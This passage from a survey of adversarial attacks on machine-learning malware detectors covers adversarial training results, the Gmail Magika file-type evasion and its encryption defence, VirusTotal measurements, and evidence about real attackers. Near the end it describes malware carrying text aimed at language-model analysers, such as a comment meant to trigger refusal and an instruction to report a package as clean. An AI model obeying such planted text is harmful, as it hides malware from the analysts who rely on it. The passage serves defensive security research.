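| Neural network, RAMDA | EvadeDroid | 59.4 | 65.4 | 84.8 |
| Linear, DREBIN | White-box | 46.1 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| Linear, DREBIN | EvadeDroid | 52.6 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Linear, RAMDA | White-box | 74.9 | 35.4 | 35.1 |
| Linear, RAMDA | EvadeDroid | 76.7 | 72.5 | 23.3 |

Counting the decision tree, training on realistic examples beat training on both kinds of vector in only three of 12 such comparisons, all with the neural network. The benefit of training on realistic examples could also be very narrow. The neural network with DREBIN features gained 63.6 points against the white-box attack it had trained on, but only 0.3 against EvadeDroid.

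The linear model gained a lot from PGD training, but its F1 on unaltered apps fell from 86.1 to 72.6 with DREBIN features, and from 71.3 to 51.8 with RAMDA, in the white-box comparisons. Training on realistic examples lowered its F1 by about one point or less. The neural network's F1 hardly changed with any kind of training.

The "realistic examples" in Rubik are feature vectors, not rebuilt apps. Altering an app takes more than 200 seconds, so the researchers worked out in advance how each program change affects the features and applied those effects to vectors, which takes about one second. The tests apparently used the same shortcut, because testing a detector on 1,000 malicious apps took only about 13 minutes. Rubik therefore mostly compares unrestricted vectors with vectors built from known program changes. It would miss any side effect that appears only in a rebuilt app.

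Bostani and colleagues conclude that the success of hardening depends on the type of model, the share of adversarial examples in training and the feature set. Linear models and decision trees often lose accuracy on ordinary apps as the perturbation budget grows, while deep networks mostly keep it. The share of adversarial examples controls the balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy, with too few giving little protection and too many sometimes badly damaging a linear model. Dense feature sets with few dimensions make hardening more effective if the model and the training attack suit them.

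Their last conclusion is that robustness depends more on training with changes to the same features that attackers change than on how smooth the boundary between malicious and benign is. In one series, a decision tree's robustness fell from 58.1% to 18.8% when the training budget rose from 50 to 55 features, while the measured roughness of its boundary barely changed. At a budget of 60, robustness was back at 49.2%. This suggests that roughness predicts robustness poorly, but a drop and recovery that large may also reflect chance in training.

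They also warn against four mistakes in evaluating hardened detectors. One is to compare robustness after hardening without considering where each detector started. They propose measuring the share of the possible improvement that training achieved:

relative robustness = (R_h − R_v) / (100 − R_v)

where R_h and R_v are the percentages for the hardened and untreated detector. A detector that improves from 20% to 60% and one that improves from 70% to 85% have both achieved half of what was possible, although the first gained 40 points and the second only 15.

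An attacker with full knowledge of the detector is not always the worst case. EvadeDroid often did better than the white-box attack against neural networks hardened with PGD, because it could make different changes to the app. Repeating an experiment reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it, so repetition alone isn't enough to make a result reliable. It is also impractical in a study of this size.

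The fourth mistake is to call examples realisable without checking all the constraints that apply to real programs, such as robustness to preprocessing.

### Why the studies disagree

The number of features explains some of the disagreement. Vector training left no gap with PDFRate's 135 features but a large one with the thousands of paths in SL2013, and Rubik found hardening more effective with RAMDA's compact features than with DREBIN's. In a small feature space, a search is more likely to find the changes that a file attack makes. But MaMaDroid's vector training failed because the file attack moved many probabilities together, and the vector attacks did not.

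The effect of unrealistic training examples also depends on the detector. Rubik's neural network kept its accuracy when trained on unrestricted vectors, but its linear model did not. According to Bostani and colleagues, Lucas and colleagues found that unrealistic examples made detectors of raw bytes reasonably robust but significantly less accurate on unaltered files. A study that reports only robustness would therefore miss one of the main advantages of realistic examples, which is that they can do less harm to accuracy.

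The choice of test attack has the largest effect. Most of the big gaps in favour of file training come from tests that used the same attack as training. Berger and colleagues' attacks didn't even adapt to the hardened detector. When Tong and colleagues changed the attack, file training often did much worse than vector training. A developer who expects one known attack has good reason to train on its files, but one who doesn't know what to expect needs to test with file attacks that weren't used in training.

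### A useful vector need not be realisable

A detector can learn something true about real programs from a feature vector that no program could have. In the earlier worked example, adding features A and B to a sample that scores 2.5 produces a vector that evades detection, but no real program has that vector because adding B also adds C. A real program with A, B, C and D also evades detection, scoring −0.3.

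Suppose the developer trains the detector on the impossible vector, labelled as malware, and this shrinks the weights of A and B from −1.5 and −1.2 to −0.8 and −0.7. The real program now scores 2.5 − 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.9, so the detector catches it. Training on the impossible vector helps here because it relied on the same weakness as the real program.

A realisable vector can also be useless for training. Suppose the developer trains on a working program that evades detection by adding another feature, E, which is rare in benign software. The detector can learn to treat E as a sign of malware without changing the weights of A, B and D, so the program with A, B, C and D still evades it. Something similar may have happened to the PDFRate-R detector that learned to resist EvadeML but not Mimicry+.

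A vector's realisability is the same for every classifier that uses those features, because it depends only on the feature mapping and on what programs can do. Its usefulness for training varies with the classifier, the rest of the training data and later attacks. A small retraining gap therefore doesn't validate an attack success rate measured on vectors. In the botnet experiment, every PGD vector broke the rules of network traffic and so was not a real evasion, but training on these vectors worked as well as training on examples that obeyed the rules.

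## Tests on detectors in use and evidence about real attackers

A working file that evades a research classifier may still be caught by a security product, because a product contains much more than one classifier. The table lists what else can stop the file.

| Obstacle | Why evading one research classifier may not be enough |
|---|---|
| Unknown features and thresholds | The attacker may not know what the product measures or what score triggers an alarm |
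| File-type routing | The product may send the file to a scanner that specialises in its type |
| Signatures | The file may still match a pattern from known malware |
| Behaviour monitoring | The program's actions may give it away when it runs, if not the first time then later |
| Cloud reputation | The vendor's servers may have a record of the file or its source, or may distrust a file that no other customer has |
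| Updates | The vendor can add a signature or retrain a model after the attack begins |
| Human analysts | An expert may examine a file that the software finds merely suspicious |

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that each combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, so few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also delays its response, which makes it hard for an attacker to work out which change helped.

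Multiplying the evasion rates for separate layers gives the combined rate only if evading one layer is independent of evading the other. Suppose 60% of altered files evade a static classifier and 10% of all the altered files evade behaviour monitoring. If the two are independent, 6% of the files evade both. If every file that evades behaviour monitoring also evades the classifier, 10% evade both.

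Layers can also depend on one another, so an error in one prevents another from working. Researchers at Google found a case of this in Gmail.

### A neural network in Gmail's malware pipeline

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied how Gmail checks attachments. Gmail works in three stages because running the most thorough scanners on every file would be too slow and expensive. A fast scan looks for signatures. If it finds nothing, other software identifies the file's type, and a scanner for that type then examines the file. One component that identifies file types is Magika, a neural network that Google also publishes as open-source software.

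Magika estimates the probability that a file belongs to each of 113 types, using 1,536 bytes from its beginning, middle and end. It doesn't judge whether the file is malicious. Because Magika is more accurate than the older rules, Google could send 11% more files to its specialised scanners for malicious documents. But if Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the PDF scanner may never examine it, and the attacker gets past that scanner without having to fool it.

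At the time of the study, Gmail used the same Magika model that Google had published, so anyone could compute its gradients. This makes Magika an exception to the argument in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, that gradient attacks are impractical because real attackers lack this kind of access to a deployed model.

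Nasr and colleagues first ignored the rules of the file formats and tested 1,130 files, ten of each type. Changing five bytes made Magika misidentify about 90% of them. They then changed only bytes that the format allows to vary, in seven common formats including PDF, Word and JavaScript. With up to 13 changed bytes, the success rate was 90%, and with no limit it was 100%. Keeping the files valid therefore made the attack somewhat harder but didn't prevent it. The two tests used different mixes of file types, so the difference between 5 and 13 bytes isn't a precise measure of how much harder it became.

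These rates count misidentified files, not malware that reached a recipient. The only evidence about the whole pipeline is one malicious PDF, which Gmail delivered to a second account the researchers controlled. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and they also had to get past Gmail's other file-type checks, which involved renaming the file. The new name could prevent the file from opening on some recipients' computers, though it did open on a version of Linux. The paper doesn't report whether Gmail delivered the same PDF with every change except the one aimed at Magika, so it is unclear how much Magika's error contributed.

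The researchers then looked for a defence. One option was to retrain Magika from a different random starting point and keep the new version private. An attack built on one substitute model then succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, but attacks built on more substitutes were much more effective. Another option was to harden Magika by training it on files with changed bytes. This lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training used changes of up to ten bytes, and to below 90% with 15.

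The chosen defence uses one round of AES encryption with a secret key to scramble a file's bytes before the model processes them. An attacker without the key can't easily train a substitute model that makes the same mistakes. Even with 512 substitute models, the attack had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

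The drop in the attack's success rate, from 90% with 13 bytes changed to 20% with 50, isn't all due to scrambling, because the first attacker had Gmail's actual model and the second had only imitations. An attacker who obtained the key, or who could send a very large number of test files, might still succeed. The researchers also measured the defence by whether Magika identified file types correctly, so they have no figures for the rate at which Gmail delivered malware before and after the change.

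Attacks on a stand-alone model such as MalConv measure how often altered files cross that model's threshold, whereas the Gmail study followed an error through a working service to its consequence. Testing the PDF scanner alone would not have revealed the weakness, because the scanner made no error, and testing Magika alone would have revealed the errors but not what they led to. However, a single delivered file proves that an attack was possible but does not show how often it would work.

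The study also qualifies a claim by Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers must bypass every layer of a system. In Gmail, an attacker who got past the file-type checks could avoid the most relevant scanner.

### Altered Windows programs on commercial scanners

Few researchers can study a product from the inside as Nasr and colleagues did. Many instead submit altered files to VirusTotal and count how many of its antivirus scanners flag each one. Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021) did this with 95 malicious Windows programs in *Malware Makeover*. Their attack rewrites a program's instructions without changing its behaviour. It chooses the changes using the gradients of research neural networks that read raw bytes. They submitted the files that had evaded those networks to 68 scanners.

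| Version of the malware | Median number of scanners that flagged a file |
|---|---|
| Original | 55 |
| Packed with a popular tool | 59 |
| Instructions changed at random | 42 to 43 |
| Instructions changed to evade the research networks | 33 to 36 |

The random changes are a useful control because almost any change to a file can stop a signature from matching. They account for more than half of the drop from 55. The rest presumably came from aiming the changes at the research networks, which suggests that some products shared weaknesses with those networks. Among the 15 vendors that advertised machine learning, the median fell from 12 to between 7 and 9. One popular product missed 85% of the files from one version of the attack.

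These results describe products as they were in 2021 or earlier, and vendors have had years to update them. Lucas and colleagues point out that a product's full set of defences may still stop a file that evades static detection.

### Transfer between detectors with different features

An attack transfers if changes made to evade one detector also evade another. Lucas and colleagues' attack on research networks evaded more commercial scanners than random changes did, so it seems to have partly transferred. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used the same kinds of change to test transfer between three detectors with very different features.

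The detectors were MalConv, which reads raw bytes, a random forest that used some of EMBER's features, and ssdeep. Ssdeep reduces each file to a short code, which is similar for similar files, and compares it with the codes of known files. The table shows the share of malware that each detector caught before and after the attack. The starting rates vary because the set of files that the software could process differed between attacks.

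| Detector attacked | MalConv | Random forest | ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 80% → 38% | 77% → 74% | 100% → 97% |
| Random forest | 84% → 84% | 60% → 46% | 100% → 96% |
| ssdeep | 81% → 81% | 85% → 75% | 100% → 17% |

Each attack did the most damage to the detector it targeted, but some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The attack on the random forest lowered the forest's detection rate by only 14 points, so there was little effect to transfer to other detectors. The ssdeep database contained the original version of every test file, so ssdeep only had to recognise an altered copy, an advantage that a product doesn't have when it encounters new malware.

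Salman and colleagues conclude that a majority vote among the three detectors can substantially reduce the threat. Of 606 malicious files, the vote caught 94% before any attack, 95% after the attack on the random forest, 76% after the attack on MalConv and 54% after the attack on ssdeep. Evading ssdeep alone was enough to defeat the vote on nearly half of the files because the other two detectors also missed some malware. None of the attacks tried to evade all three detectors together, as an attacker who knew about the vote would.

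Evading several detectors may require more changes, which can leave detectable traces. Salman and colleagues trained a classifier to tell altered files from originals. It recognised over 99% of the files altered to evade MalConv or the random forest, although most of these had changed little. It recognised only 71% of the files altered to evade ssdeep, although these had changed much more. The attacks made different kinds of changes, and the kind seems to have affected detection more than the amount.

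### The same apps on VirusTotal over eight days

Vendors can also learn from the files that researchers submit. Dell’Orco, Valeriani and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Antivirus against Elusive Android Malware over Time*, took 140 malicious Android apps and hid each one in four ways. They tested the originals and the altered apps on 79 VirusTotal scanners in December 2024, then repeated the test every two days. The table shows the total detections for each version, out of a possible 11,060.

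| Version | First day | After two days | After eight days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,464 | 4,464 | 4,464 |
| Obfuscated | 2,018 | 2,655 | 2,672 |
| Compressed | 642 | 1,949 | 2,032 |
| Encrypted | 521 | 770 | 818 |
| Hidden in images | 357 | 660 | 694 |

Detections of the compressed apps tripled within two days, so testing the same files at the start and end of that period could have led to very different conclusions.

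Some of the new detections were responses to the malware's packaging, which a real attacker could replace and an innocent developer might share. For every method except obfuscation, the researchers had placed the malware inside a harmless guessing game. When they later submitted the game on its own, four scanners flagged it. Two of these stopped after the researchers replaced the digital signature that identifies an app's developer, but the other two continued. The researchers then put the signature from the experiment on an unrelated app that no scanner had flagged, and scanners began to flag that app too.

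Dell'Orco and colleagues conclude that VirusTotal experiments aren't reproducible. They recommend finishing the tests as quickly as possible and replacing the packaging and signature between experiments. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) instead studied the changes over time. The researchers followed altered apps for a month and collected more than 971,000 VirusTotal reports on 179,000 apps, according to the abstract on the Internetware 2025 website.

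### Why scanner counts are a poor measure of protection

Even on a single day, the number of scanners that flag a file is a poor measure of how well people are protected. A customer typically relies on one product, and some products have far more customers than others, so if 35 of 68 scanners flag a file, a customer doesn't necessarily have a 51% chance of being protected. Because some companies license another company's detection engine, the scanners' results also aren't independent, and one engine's error can count several times.

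A scanner on VirusTotal may also have different settings from the product that customers install. The full product could block a file that the scanner missed by using information the scanner lacks, such as how the file reached a customer's computer and what it did there, so the count of detections can understate protection. The count can also overstate protection, because a scanner that flagged every file would add to it while being useless to customers.

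The number of scanners that return a result also varies, from 51 to 72 in Salman and colleagues' test of 707 programs. Altered malware triggered noticeably fewer scanners than the originals, but at least half still flagged nearly every malicious file. This supports using several detectors but doesn't show which products failed.

### What attackers do in practice

Attackers constantly alter malware, but usually not in response to a particular classifier. Packing a program or obfuscating its code to make it harder to understand can defeat signatures and slow down human analysts. Developers of benign apps also obfuscate their code to protect it. A packed or obfuscated file that evades a learned detector is therefore not evidence that its author was trying to fool a classifier. An attacker who targets a classifier chooses changes using the classifier's outputs, an imitation of it or knowledge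 about it.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incidents that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which are fake websites designed to steal information such as passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. Among a small number of the others, the researchers found tricks known for decades and no evidence that anyone had used gradients. This is only indirect evidence about malware, because a web page is much easier to change than a compiled program.

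The effort an attack takes may explain the preference for simple tactics. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team was the first. Fewer queries may therefore have meant more human work, which research papers rarely measure.

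By 2026, security companies were reporting malware aimed at a different kind of AI, the language models that help analysts examine suspicious code. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a report for the security group Cisco Talos, calls this "AI-analysis evasion". In *GuardBreaker* (2026), the security company ESET describes an example it found in a malicious script used against targets in Ukraine. The script contained a comment that had no effect on how it ran but was designed to trigger a language model's safety rules, so that the model would refuse to analyse the rest of the file. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) links the script to UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia.

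The Japanese trade publication ITmedia, in *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」* (2026), describes similar cases in public collections of software packages. One package contained instructions to report it as clean, and another contained a huge amount of repeated text, apparently to exhaust the model's capacity. The article describes what the attackers intended but gives no figures on how often they succeeded.

These attackers altered real files because they expected AI to examine them, so these cases are closer to a problem-space attack than ordinary packing is. But they exploited a weakness specific to language models, which don't reliably separate the material they are analysing from the instructions they should follow. The same text would affect EMBER's decision trees only through small changes in features such as byte counts. The cases therefore don't show that attackers are optimising malware against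 the kind of classifier that most researchers test.

UAC-0099 hasn't abandoned older methods either. According to ITmedia, its malware in another recent attack checked whether conventional analysis tools were running.

### Why few known cases don't prove few attempts

A successful attack is less likely to appear in the evidence than a failed one. A file that evades every defence may never be examined, and an incident database contains only what people discover and report. The phishing data have a similar gap, because they consist of pages that the detector was uncertain about. An attacker who aimed for the lowest possible score, as Biggio and colleagues recommend, would produce pages that the detector confidently classified as benign, and these would not have been among the 9,000.

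Even analysts who have the file may not be able to tell how the attacker chose the changes. Content copied from a benign program looks much the same whether the attacker guessed that it would help or found it through thousands of queries. The vendor may also have no record of those queries. With an open-source model such as Magika, an attacker can run the whole search on a private computer, and the vendor receives only the finished file.

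Suppose attackers released 1,000 files optimised against a classifier. If analysts examined 5% of them and recognised the method in 2% of those, there would be one known case. With only 100 such files, there would most likely be none. If analysts have found no cases, attackers may therefore have released no such files or hundreds of them.

The lack of evidence supports the idea that such attacks are common but hidden equally weakly. For example, the files in Joyce and colleagues' collection could have escaped VirusTotal's scanners because they were new, packed or optimised against a classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot prove whether real attackers compute gradients, and call for forensic methods to help find out.

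A better reason to expect few attacks of this kind is that simpler methods still work, at least briefly. In Dell’Orco and colleagues' experiment, ordinary compression cut first-day detections by 86% and required no information about any classifier. An attacker who needs only a day or two before the scanners catch up has little reason to try anything more difficult.
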